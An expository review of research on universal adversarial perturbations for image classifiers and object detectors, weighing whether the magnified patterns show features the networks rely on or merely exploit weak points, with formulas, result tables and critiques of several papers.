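# Whether universal adversarial perturbations reveal which features object detectors rely on

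## Universal perturbations, object detectors and the question of reliance

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern of small pixel changes, usually too faint to notice, that alters an image-recognition model's output on most images it is added to. When researchers compute the pattern to push the model towards a particular class and then magnify it, they can often see something recognisable in it, such as a bird's head or the outline of a truck. Some researchers take these shapes as evidence of what the model uses to recognise birds or trucks. This inference is disputed even for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image and were used in most of the experiments. It is less certain still for object detectors, which pick out objects such as pedestrians and signs in the view of a car's camera.

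### What the models output

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a number, called a class score, for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a final step turns the scores into confidences that add up to one. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier always predicts one of these classes, even for a photograph of an empty road.

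An object detector returns a list of the objects it finds in a picture, with a box, a class and a confidence score for each. The list's length varies with the picture, and it may be empty. Many detectors score a large number of candidate boxes, then drop those with low confidence and delete near-duplicates. A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it can miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. An attack on a detector therefore needs a different objective from the classifier objective described below. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that universal perturbations began with classifiers and that researchers later extended them to object detection and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel).

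Engineers often describe both kinds of model as feature extractors, but a feature can be defined without reference to a particular model. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) defines a useful feature as a function of the image that correlates positively with the correct label. Informally, the function computes some property of the picture, such as its colour. If cows mostly stand on grass in the photographs, green along the bottom of the frame would count as a useful feature for "cow". A property can predict cows across a whole dataset even if a given network ignores it, so the claim that a pattern contains a feature of a class is weaker than the claim that the network recognises the class by that feature.

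### The 2016 result

By 2016 researchers had known for some years that a tiny, carefully computed change to a photograph could make a classifier mislabel it. Each such change belonged to one photograph, and disturbing another meant computing another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single change could work on nearly all photographs. Write C(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to image x, and δ for the perturbation, which is a list of pixel changes as long as the image. Their definition sets two conditions:

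- C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) for at least a share ρ of natural images x
- ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The inequality between labels is the fooling condition. It compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the true label, so any change of label satisfies it. How large ρ must be for a perturbation to count as "universal" depends on context; Park and colleagues note that there is no natural cutoff.

The bound on ‖δ‖ₚ is the perturbation budget. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and p specifies which norm. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with a budget of ε = 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value can change by more than 10. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change in one place if the rest of the picture barely changes. The 2016 experiments used budgets of 10 for the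 ∞-norm and 2,000 for the 2-norm. An average test image had norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so the perturbation was about 4 per cent of the size of the image by either measure.

The team computed patterns from 10,000 training photographs and tested them on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, which were not used in the computation. With the budget of 10 per pixel value, the patterns changed the label on 77.8 per cent of the validation images for VGG-19 and 93.7 per cent for VGG-F, with four other networks in between. On CaffeNet, another of the six, a universal pattern with a 2-norm of 2,000 changed about 85 per cent of the labels, while random noise of the same size changed 10 per cent, so the size of the change does not explain the effect. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels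 on new images.

A less famous observation from the same paper bears more directly on features. The fooling condition doesn't favour any class, yet GoogLeNet assigned most of the perturbed images to a small number of labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called dominant. The untargeted perturbation therefore behaved, to a fair extent, like a targeted one. They guessed that the dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

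### Aiming at one class

Much of the later work aims on purpose. A targeted universal perturbation is one that a researcher optimises to make the model report a chosen class t whatever the picture shows. Park and colleagues write the search as a minimisation over all δ within the budget:

minimise E[ L(f(x + δ), t) ] subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) is the list of class scores for the perturbed image. L is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model's confidence in class t rises. E is the average over images. The formula does not use the true label of x, and the network's parameters stay fixed while the pattern changes.

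The search can start from a blank pattern and repeat a short cycle. The researcher adds the current pattern to every image in a batch (128 or 256 images in Park's experiments) and computes, for each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern, which is how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value went up slightly. Averaging these gradients over the batch makes the result universal, because a pixel change that helps on half the images and hurts equally on the other half cancels out, while one that helps a little on almost every image remains. The researcher then moves the pattern a short step in the direction that lowers the average loss. If the pattern now exceeds the budget, the researcher projects it back inside. Under the largest-change norm, this means setting every value beyond ε back to ε, and under the 2-norm, it means shrinking the whole pattern until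 it fits. The cycle then repeats with the next batch.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, posed the untargeted problem in this averaged form, except that each step raises the training loss to drive images out of their correct classes. The 2016 procedure had gone through the images one at a time, found the smallest extra push that would change each label, and added up the pushes. The averaged version ran about thirteen times faster, but a high average loss does not guarantee that most images are misclassified. Because the loss has no upper limit, one badly misclassified image could in principle dominate the average and leave a pattern that did little to the others. Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss of any single image to prevent this.

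The success rate of a perturbation is the share of test images on which it has its intended effect. A targeted pattern succeeds when the model reports the target class t. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) excludes images that already belong to class t, which the model would mostly label t anyway. Without any defence, targeted patterns succeeded on 58 to 99.7 per cent of the remaining images across seven networks and five datasets, so the effect is not confined to the networks of 2016.

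In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) designed patterns to make models label images as "sea lion", changing each pixel value by at most 10. VGG-16 mislabelled about 94 per cent of the perturbed images and labelled 83 per cent as sea lions. AlexNet, an older network, mislabelled 90 per cent but labelled only 49 per cent as sea lions. It matters which rate a paper reports, because only the rate of sea-lion labels bears on whether the pattern contains sea-lion features.

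### Why a pattern for all images might be evidence about the model

Computing an image-specific perturbation involves the same minimisation, but over one image instead of an average across many, which makes the problem easier. Shafahi and colleagues note that changing each pixel value by at most 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier considerably, whereas earlier universal patterns had used a limit of 10. The resulting perturbation usually has no effect on other photographs, and it looks like noise when magnified. Park and colleagues computed patterns targeting the class "bird" from increasingly large sets of images. The pattern for a single image contained nothing recognisable, and bird-like shapes became obvious only when one pattern had to work on roughly 64 images or more.

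The usual argument is that a perturbation computed for one photograph can exploit accidents of that photograph, such as a shadow that already nudges the scores towards another class, but averaging over many photographs cancels effects that help on only one. The resulting universal perturbation is a direction in which the model's output changes the same way for thousands of photographs. Since these photographs have little in common, the argument goes, the consistency presumably comes from the model.

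Geometric evidence supports this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, for each of many images, the smallest perturbation that carries it across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the prediction changes. These perturbations were concentrated in relatively few dimensions, whereas they would have pointed in unrelated directions if the boundary were oriented independently around each image. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 leading directions changed the label on nearly 38 per cent of new images, against 10 per cent for unrestricted noise of equal size. In a follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations must exist when the boundary curves systematically along directions that different images share.

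A universal pattern probably reflects something stable in the model, but it also depends on the single dataset the images come from and on the researcher's choice of perturbation budget and loss. Even if the model is consistently sensitive in one direction, that does not by itself show that the model uses that direction to recognise birds.

### Response and reliance

Responding to a pattern is different from relying on a feature. A response is a change in the model's output when someone adds a pattern to the image, which is what success rates measure. A model relies on a feature if its correct output on ordinary images, with nothing added, depends on that feature, so that removing the feature changes the output.

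A household smoke alarm can respond to something without relying on it. Steam from a hot shower sets off many alarms, but they would still sound in perfectly dry air when toast burns. An optical alarm responds to steam because it registers light scattered by particles in the air, and water droplets scatter light much as smoke does. Somebody who knew this could use the steam to learn what the alarm relies on, but without that knowledge they might wrongly conclude from a repeatable experiment that it detects damp. A bird-shaped pattern that makes a classifier label most pictures "bird" could mislead in the same way. A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show numerically how responding to a feature differs from relying on it.

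Measuring how much a network relies on a feature requires removing that feature, and the result can differ from that of other tests. A widely cited claim holds that convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier for most of this period, depend more on texture than on shape when trained on ImageNet. The evidence came from forced-choice tests, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another in a single picture and record which class the network reports. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time, and found no inherent texture bias but a pronounced reliance on local shape. The cue a network follows when two conflict therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much its performance drops without that cue. Suppression is also an imperfect test, because it weakens a feature without eliminating it.

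Researchers disagree about how much a network's response to an adversarial pattern shows about the features it relies on. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that the directions in which a classifier is most vulnerable are the same ones it uses to classify, so universal perturbations would show the features the model uses. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, argue that a universal perturbation, because it is made by fooling the network, reaches regions of image space that the network has not learned, and so exposes weak points rather than the learned category. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use visible patches from an image generator instead of faint pixel changes. They use these patches to form hypotheses about what a network associates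 with a class, then test them by pasting one natural image into another.

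## The view that the patterns are features the model uses

Jetley and colleagues hold that a network identifies a bird by adding up fairly simple responses to particular arrangements of pixel values, and that it responds the same way whether an arrangement comes from a real bird or from an optimiser. A universal perturbation with a bird-shaped pattern would then work because it contains a concentrated version of a feature that already raises the bird score on ordinary photographs. If they are right, the pattern is direct evidence that the network relies on that feature, and removing the vulnerability necessarily reduces accuracy.

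### Directions that belong to a class

An image with n pixel values is a point in a space of n dimensions, and adding a perturbation moves that point in some direction. To find the directions that matter to a class, such as "frog", Jetley and colleagues take each image that the network does not label as a frog and move it to the nearest point where the label changes to "frog". They find this point with DeepFool, an algorithm that approximates the smallest change that alters a label. There, the frog score equals the score of the class the network had preferred.

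They then measure how the boundary curves there. Let g be the frog score minus the competing score, so that g is zero on the boundary and positive on the frog side. For a step of length s in direction d from a boundary point x, the standard second-order approximation is:

g(x + s·d) ≈ s (∇g · d) + ½ s² (dᵀHd)

Here ∇g is the gradient of g, and H is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. Reversing the step flips the sign of the first term but not the second, because s is squared in the second. So if dᵀHd is positive, a long enough step in either direction favours "frog". If it is negative, a long enough step in either direction leads out of "frog". If it is close to zero, the second term has little effect.

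The team averages H over all the images and computes the eigenvectors of the average, which are a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number giving its mean curvature. As with gradients, averaging mostly washes out whatever appears at only a few images. (Strictly, many of these networks are piecewise linear and have no curvature at all. The numerical method in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary.)

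When the team moved real images along these directions, the class scores changed as the approximation predicts. Along the most positively curved direction for a class, that class's score overtook the highest competing score, and the share of images reclassified as that class grew with distance. Along negatively curved directions, images of the class stopped being classified as that class. Moving images along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range of distances. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, classified a deer as a frog after faint diamond striping was added to the image.

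Subtracting a pattern usually worked about as well as adding it, which seems odd if the pattern is a feature. Jetley and colleagues suggest this is because a useful descriptor has to ignore the sign of the contrast. For example, a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label.

They also found that the curve of score against distance had nearly the same shape whichever photograph they started from. If a is the amount of direction d present in an image and r is everything else in it, the class score is roughly a sum of two separate parts:

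score(a, r) ≈ u(a) + v(r)

The rest of the photograph moves the curve up or down but hardly changes its shape. This is probably the best reason to take the view seriously, because it means that the network's response to the pattern depends little on the rest of the image. It would also explain the dominant labels found in 2016, since a direction that strongly affects the scores tends to favour particular classes even when no class was targeted.

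### Removing everything except those directions

The evidence so far shows only that the network responds to these patterns. To test whether it relies on them, Jetley and colleagues selected the most curved directions for each class, pooled them across all classes, and projected every image onto the space these directions span, discarding the rest of the image. In many cases, a relatively small number of directions was enough to determine the classifications, and whether the directions curved positively or negatively made little difference. The flattest directions were far less useful. Along the most curved directions, accuracy was almost the same on test images as on training images, so the network had not merely memorised quirks of its training set.

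They then projected existing adversarial perturbations, including universal ones, onto the same spaces. Spaces that supported higher accuracy contained a larger share of each perturbation. When they restricted DeepFool's search to a given space, it found small perturbations only if that space contained directions useful for classification. For ImageNet networks, they replaced the curvature calculation with a method that needs less compute, which stacks many DeepFool perturbations and extracts their common directions. This method had reproduced the accuracy trends on the smaller datasets.

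The clearest numbers come from a cruder way of discarding directions. The team removed fine detail from 2,000 ImageNet test images by shrinking them and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet. They did the same to perturbations that DeepFool had computed for the unmodified network, then multiplied those perturbations by various factors.

| Resolution kept (pixels per side) | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed, original strength | Strength × 2 | Strength × 5 | Strength × 10 |
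|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (full) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

The results in the original-strength column appear to count against the view. Reducing the images to 200 pixels lowers accuracy by only two points but removes two thirds of the vulnerability, whereas the view would lead one to expect the two to fall together. Jetley and colleagues reply that DeepFool moves an image only just across the decision boundary, so almost any change to the network undoes the effect. Doubling the perturbation restores much of the effect at 200 pixels. At 100 pixels, the perturbation must be ten times as large to change 88 per cent of the labels, though its 2-norm is still only about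 1.5 per cent of the image's. They add that an attacker who computes perturbations directly for the modified network doesn't need the extra strength, because the network remains sensitive along whatever directions it still uses to classify.

Projection comes much closer to testing reliance than a success rate does, but it leaves two gaps. First, the experiment pools the directions of all classes, so it does not measure how much recognising frogs, for example, depends on the frog directions. Second, accuracy may hold up in the spaces where DeepFool needed only small perturbations simply because those spaces preserve more of the image. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR, projected images kept most of their magnitude in these spaces, and the object was still recognisable in the examples shown. Jetley and colleagues take this as support for their view that the adversarial directions lie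 in the same part of image space as the objects, and that the fault is in how the network responds to those directions. Comparing spaces that preserve equal amounts of the image but differ in curvature would help to separate the two explanations.

The patterns can be features the model uses even if people can't recognize anything in them. When Jetley's team displayed the directions as pictures, they found low-level structures "devoid of a clear semantic link to the associated classes". On their account, the network recognizes frogs by simpler features than people do, and these work well enough on test images.

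### Which of two inputs decides the scores

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on the shape of decision boundaries. Instead of keeping only the highest class score, as most analyses do, they treat the whole list of 1,000 as a description of the features to which the network responds in an input. Then they take two inputs a and b, add them pixel by pixel to make c, and ask whether the scores for c resemble those for a or those for b. Their measure is the Pearson correlation, which for two lists X and Y is

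r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It equals 1 when one list is an exact rising straight-line function of the other, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Their first example adds two photographs, a and b, picked at random from ImageNet. VGG19's scores for the sum correlate at 0.88 with its scores for b and at 0.19 with its scores for a, and it labels both b and the sum "wood rabbit". A person would see the sum as a double exposure, but the network's output mostly reflects b.

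One pair is weak evidence, so they repeated the test with 1,000 pairs. In 445 of them, the network gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96 per cent of the time. In the other 555, the network gave the sum a label that matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer, averaging 0.63 and 0.33. The correlation is therefore a good guide to which input dominates when one does, but in more than half the pairs neither did.

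Adding random noise to a photograph gives a baseline. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores for the noisy photograph correlate at 0.91 with those for the clean photograph, but only weakly with those for the noise alone.

With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the perturbed photograph instead follow those for the perturbation alone. Their correlation with the scores for the clean photograph falls close to zero, even though a person sees almost nothing but the photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominates the photograph, but less strongly. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state the conclusion most bluntly in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, a short version of the same work. They write that universal perturbations are the features and that images behave like noise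 to them. They distinguish this from what they take to be Jetley's claim, that universal perturbations exploit highly curved directions to behave like features. In their view, the perturbation itself contains the features, regardless of the image it is added to.

This reasoning may be circular. The optimiser searched for a pattern that produces "sea lion" on nearly any photograph, and any such pattern must override the photographs. Showing the pattern alone is in effect adding it to a blank picture. The finding that the pattern dominates may therefore show only that the optimisation worked.

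The best reply comes from perturbations computed for a single image. Zhang and colleagues made one with the same target, "sea lion", and it also changed the label. But the scores for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed photograph, which the clean photograph's scores matched better. The perturbation behaved like noise by itself and formed sea-lion features only when combined with the photograph it was made for. An optimiser can therefore produce the target label without creating a pattern that acts as a feature by itself.

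This reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that success on a single image does not imply dominance, but the dispute is about success on thousands of images, which may still imply it. The method does weaken the objection a little, because its objective raises only the target class's score, stopping once that score exceeds the next highest by a set margin, and does not directly push the other 999. The correlation covers all 1,000 scores, so some of the agreement goes beyond what was directly optimised. How much is hard to judge, because an input with a high sea-lion score will presumably also score highly for similar animals.

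### Replacing ImageNet with other photographs

If photographs are only background to the pattern, it should hardly matter which ones are used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns for eight target classes with images from ImageNet and from three other collections, then tested them all on ImageNet photographs. For VGG16, the patterns produced the target label on 75.0 per cent of test images when computed with ImageNet, 75.1 per cent with COCO and 74.7 per cent with Pascal VOC (both collections for object detection), and 73.4 per cent with Places365, a collection of scenes. Of the five networks, VGG19 had the largest drop, from 71.6 per cent with ImageNet to 64.5 per cent with Places365. For most networks, the results varied less between collections than between target classes.

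This makes it less likely that the patterns mainly reflect the images used to compute them. The procedure does not require ImageNet's own photographs, so most of the sea-lion content presumably comes from the network's parameters.

Images are not literally equivalent to noise, however. Zhang and colleagues got worse patterns when they used plain white images or random noise as the background instead of photographs. Photographs apparently constrain the pattern in ways that random noise does not, perhaps because they contain edges and textures that affect the same scores. The photographs need not come from ImageNet.

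A sea-lion pattern computed for AlexNet also caused errors on the four other networks, with success rates between 47 and 60 per cent if any mistake counts, but those networks labelled at most 0.13 per cent of the images "sea lion". The sea-lion label transferred more often between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. A pattern computed for VGG19 made VGG16 report a sea lion on 44.5 per cent of images, and one computed for VGG16 made VGG19 do so on 13.7 per cent. These results are compatible with the view that the patterns are features the model uses, because different networks may use different features. They do rule out reading the pattern as a general depiction of sea lions that any competent network would recognise.

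Zhang et al.'s definition of "feature" limits what these correlations can establish. They treat the scores as the feature representation, so anything the scores respond to counts as a feature. Their experiments show convincingly that universal patterns produce strong, self-contained responses. But they never remove the sea-lion features from real photographs of sea lions to see whether the network still recognises the animals.

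### From an attack to an explanation method

In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) make the most optimistic case for this view. They dispute the argument that networks must represent the world in an alien way because adversarial perturbations look like noise to people. They find it paradoxical that a representation so unlike ours could perform human visual tasks so accurately. They argue that the perturbations contain human-readable content, which a suitable procedure can bring out.

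The first attack is narrower than a universal one. It makes the model label images of one class as another, such as ostriches as zebras, while leaving its labels for other images unchanged. Half of each batch comes from the source class, and the gradients from these images push the model towards the target label. The other half comes from other classes, and its gradients reinforce the correct labels. The algorithm scales the two sets of gradients so that neither dominates, smooths them over successive steps, and keeps the pattern within the allowed perturbation size.

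When each pixel value could change by at most 15, the patterns made VGG-16 give the target label to an average of 80.6 per cent of unseen source images across ten pairs of classes. They also produced the target label for 29.9 per cent of images from other classes, even though half of each batch was used to discourage this. This result fits the idea that a pattern carries target-class content whose effect doesn't depend on the image underneath.

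To turn the attack into an explanation, Akhtar and colleagues change the procedure as follows:

1. They choose a target class and draw 256 random images from ImageNet's validation set, none of them from that class. One image serves as the "seed".
2. They compute a single pattern that moves all 256 towards the target label, with a limit of 10 per pixel value. The seed's gradient gets its own weight, so that this one image anchors the search.
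3. At each step they test whether the reversed pattern works as well or better, and keep the reversed one if so.
4. When 80 per cent of the images receive the target label, they refine the pattern.
5. They resume the search and refine again after every 50 steps, up to 300.

The test in step 3 is meant to diversify the patterns. Jetley found that class scores respond similarly to a pattern and its negative, which suggests why a reversed pattern may often work just as well.

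To refine the pattern, the researchers pass it through the network's convolutional layers without a photograph. The output is a stack of coarse maps, each showing where one of the network's internal detectors is active. They average the stack into one map and split its values into high and low groups using Otsu's method, a standard thresholding rule. They then multiply the pattern by five where the map is high and set it to zero elsewhere.

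For VGG-16 this gives well-localised shapes, which Akhtar and colleagues judge by eye to match the target classes. They also report that other networks assign the intended label to these isolated patterns with high confidence. This seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that faint targeted patterns rarely transfer, but Akhtar and colleagues tested cleaned-up patterns alone, while Zhang tested faint patterns added to photographs, whose content also affects the label.

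### What the seed and the refinement contribute

Processing this heavy may create the shapes it appears to find, especially since the refinement deletes every region to which the deep layers respond weakly. Akhtar and colleagues stress that the refinement stays faithful to the model because it uses no outside information about what objects look like. It does stay faithful to the model's responses, but repeatedly amplifying whatever the network already responds to will tend to produce a picture it responds to strongly, whether or not it depends on such features in photographs.

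Some recognisable content appears without seeding or refinement. Akhtar and colleagues ran their original attack, which uses neither, with no limit on the pattern's size until it succeeded on every unseen source image. The resulting patterns repeat visual features of the target class across the frame. This is not a clean comparison, because removing the limit changes the conditions considerably. But Zhang and colleagues kept to a limit of 10, also used neither step, and could still make out sea-lion-like shapes on close inspection. Park and colleagues likewise obtained bird-like shapes from plain optimisation. In another example from Akhtar and colleagues, shapes belonging to the class "nail" emerge during the seeded search, before any refinement.

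The two steps therefore do not seem to supply the class content, though they greatly affect how it looks. Without refinement, the pattern's energy spreads over the whole frame. The final picture shows a single, tidy, well-placed object largely because of the filter, so its neatness is not evidence that the network contains an equally neat template.

Different seeds give visibly different patterns for the same class. Akhtar and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned the class in a general way, but it could equally mean that each pattern partly reflects the researcher's arbitrary choice of seed. Their main evidence that the content comes from the network is that the computation used no images of the target class. This is a good argument that the shapes weren't copied from photographs, but it doesn't show how much the network depends on those shapes.

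Their comparison across source classes complicates the claim that such patterns are independent of images. They kept one target class while varying the source, and report that the target's features become more pronounced as the source class looks less like the target. This makes sense if the pattern supplies whatever the source images lack. When the source class already resembles the target, the pattern has to add only a few features and will leave out those that both classes share, even if the network relies on them heavily. A pattern computed from a single source class therefore shows how the target differs from that source more than it describes the target itself. This should be less of a problem for patterns computed over many classes, although they too can omit features that most photographs already contain.

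Distances between classes also support this view. On MobileNet-V2, Akhtar and colleagues measured how large an unbounded perturbation had to be to make the model classify 95 per cent of one class's training images as another class. Turning airships into school buses took a 2-norm of about 3,930, and turning school buses into airships took about 6,590. The size needed evidently depends on the starting class as well as the target. As the perturbations grew, the predicted labels mostly passed through other vehicles before reaching the target, except when the target was a school bus. This is some evidence that the patterns move images through related categories rather than unrelated ones.

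### Patterns as a substitute for photographs

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) assume that universal patterns have semantic content and use that content to compute an untargeted universal perturbation without any photographs. Earlier data-free methods typically added the pattern to random noise and optimised it to make the network's internal activity as large as possible.

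Lee and colleagues noticed that different parts of one pattern receive different labels. DenseNet-121 labelled a whole pattern "safe" (the strongbox), but labelled enlarged crops from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They therefore add noise to the unfinished pattern, cut random crops from it, enlarge them, and use them as the training images for the next step. They also randomly rotate each crop, rescale it or shuffle its blocks, and give more weight to the crops that the current pattern disturbs least.

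When each pixel value could change by at most 10, a pattern made this way for ResNet152 changed 85.65 per cent of that network's labels on ImageNet's validation images. Among earlier methods that used no photographs, the best in the comparison changed 73.15 per cent. On GoogleNet, the new method changed 81.43 per cent, below the previous best of 87.57. Methods that use real ImageNet images still did better on the network they were computed for, but a pattern computed on ResNet152 from its own crops changed 88.59 per cent of VGG16's labels, against 81.93 per cent for the better of two methods that used photographs.

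The labels on the crops are weak evidence by themselves, because the classifier has to choose some class and "brain coral" is a natural guess for almost any wrinkled texture. The ablation, in which the researchers add or remove one component at a time, is stronger evidence. Crops worked better than random noise as training images, and the random transformations strengthened the attack when applied to crops but weakened it when applied to noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the semantic content of the crops. Their explanation agrees with Zhang's experience that noise is a poor substitute for photographs, but a comparison with noise can't separate the effect of class content from that of structure in general. Crops with edges and textures that belong to no class might have helped as much.

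The result also casts doubt on the idea that each pattern represents one class. If the crop labels are meaningful, a single universal perturbation contains fragments of several classes, and their combined effect produces its usual label. Someone who magnifies such a pattern and recognises one object in it may be overlooking the parts that contribute most to that label.

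## The view that the patterns show weak points, not learned categories

Training shapes how a network labels photographs and images close to them. It has much less effect on the labels of other arrangements of pixels, yet the network labels many of those confidently too. An optimiser that can alter every pixel may therefore settle in a region where the label is more or less arbitrary, because the loss is low there. Zhao and colleagues think universal perturbations work this way, so a bird pattern would reveal only where the bird score is easy to raise.

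They don't deny that the patterns can look like something recognizable. Their own universal perturbations for CIFAR-10 contained structures of the target object, though those for ImageNet were more abstract. This is a problem for the view, because there is no obvious reason why a gap in the network's training would resemble the target class.

### Choosing pixels instead of changing them

Zhao and colleagues propose a search that leaves pixel values alone and decides only which pixels to use. The pixels come from a "canvas", an image that nobody has optimised. For a target class y, the search goes as follows:

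1. Take a canvas x_c and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. All the numbers start at 0.5.
2. Mix the canvas with an image x_n from another class: x̃ = m·x_c + (1 − m)·x_n. The mixture shows the canvas where the mask is 1 and the other image where it is 0.
3. Compute the loss −log f_y(x̃) + α·‖m‖₁/n, where f_y is the network's confidence in class y and n is the number of pixels. The first term falls as that confidence rises. The second is proportional to the average mask value, so it favours masks that use few canvas pixels. The weight α is about 0.2.
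4. Move each mask value by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat with more images from other classes. The network and the canvas stay fixed.
5. Set the largest mask values to 1 and the rest to 0, so that only a chosen share of the canvas, such as 5 per cent, remains. These pixels are the pattern.

The team repeats this with several canvases, typically five, and keeps the pattern with the lowest loss. They then paste it onto test images from other classes, mostly ones that the search did not use, and calculate its predictive power:

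PW = (share of other-class images labelled y with the pattern) / (share of real class-y images labelled y)

For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, an aeroplane pattern covering 5 per cent of the image scored 0.745. The network recognises 95.3 per cent of real aeroplanes, so the pattern made it label about 71 per cent of the other images as aeroplanes.

Zhao and colleagues compared the average scores with those of targeted universal perturbations, which may alter the whole image:

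| Pattern | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (50 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas pixels, 5% of the image | 0.609 | 0.623 |
| Canvas pixels, 5%, with strong smoothing of the mask | 0.302 | 0.272 |
| Universal perturbation, at most 8 per pixel value | 0.621 | 0.607 |
| Universal perturbation, at most 16 | 0.967 | 0.683 |
| Universal perturbation, at most 32 | 0.982 | 0.944 |

(A class-by-class breakdown in the same paper gives slightly different averages for the 5 per cent patterns, 0.59 and 0.70.)

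These scores don't separate learned content from weak points. If high predictive power means that a pattern captures what the network has learned, then universal perturbations capture about as much at a budget of 8 and more at larger budgets. The comparison understates universal perturbations on ImageNet, because Zhao and colleagues used their plain success rates without dividing by the network's accuracy, which averages about 76 per cent. Dividing by it would raise the universal figures by roughly a third. Zhao and colleagues therefore have to base their case on how each kind of pattern is found and what it looks like.

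Predictive power also measures response, since it is the pattern's success rate divided by the network's accuracy on real examples of the class. The ImageNet class "chain" shows that the score can be high even when recognition is poor. The network labels only 26 per cent of real chains correctly, but the 5 per cent pattern scores 2.385, which means that pasting it onto unrelated images makes the network label about 62 per cent of them "chain". A pattern that triggers the label more than twice as often as real chains do is hard to regard as a summary of how the network recognises chains.

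### Whether the mask search avoids the problem

Zhao and colleagues say their search cannot drift into unlearned space because it doesn't perturb anything. Yet it minimises the same cross-entropy towards class y, over images of other classes, as the search for a targeted universal perturbation. The two searches differ only in the changes they permit. Pasting can change a pixel's value by the full range from 0 to 255, and ordinary training sets contain no photographs of dogs in which a twentieth of the pixels have been replaced with parts of aeroplanes. Someone who distrusts universal perturbations because they lie outside the training data has the same reason to distrust these composites.

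Zhao and colleagues' best evidence for their method comes from backdoored networks, in which one learned feature is known in advance. To make such a network, someone adds a small mark to some of the training images and labels them all as one class, so that the network learns to report that class whenever the mark appears. Zhao and colleagues trained backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and ran their search with patterns covering only 1 per cent of the image. The search recovered the mark, sometimes slightly displaced, and the recovered pattern was highly predictive. On an ordinary network, patterns of that size had almost no effect, with an average score of 0.028. The search can therefore find something a network has learned, at least when it is a small mark that, unlike a bird, always looks the same. Zhao and colleagues report no matching test of universal perturbations, which might also have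 recovered the mark.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let the optimiser change the canvas as well as the mask. The CIFAR-10 patterns still contained parts of objects, such as a deer's antlers, but the ImageNet patterns contained nothing meaningful, and most of the selected pixels lay in the four corners of the image. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corners are the least learned regions and that optimisation tends towards them. This is their most direct evidence that optimising pixel values leads away from learned content, and it is consistent with photographers usually putting the subject near the middle. But they did not separately measure how well the network had learned the corners, so they use the concentration of pixels there both as the finding and as evidence for their explanation of it.

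The scores from this experiment are mixed. With an optimised canvas, the score for the frog pattern rose from 0.383 to 0.515, while the score for the deer pattern fell from 0.698 to 0.659. For the ImageNet class "tabby", the score fell from 0.547 to 0.164. One would expect higher scores if the optimiser had found a region where the target label was easy to obtain. Zhao and colleagues answer that keeping only 5 per cent of the altered canvas discards most of the adversarial effect. That seems plausible, but it also means that the corner patterns are a poor substitute for an ordinary universal perturbation, which covers the whole frame.

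### What the canvas contributes

Most published examples use what Zhao and colleagues call positive canvases, the photographs of the target class that the network labels most confidently. A pattern cut from a photograph of a bird will probably look like parts of a bird whatever the network has learned. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that colours and textures carry over from the canvas, but argue that the shapes come from the network because the mask determines where the pixels go.

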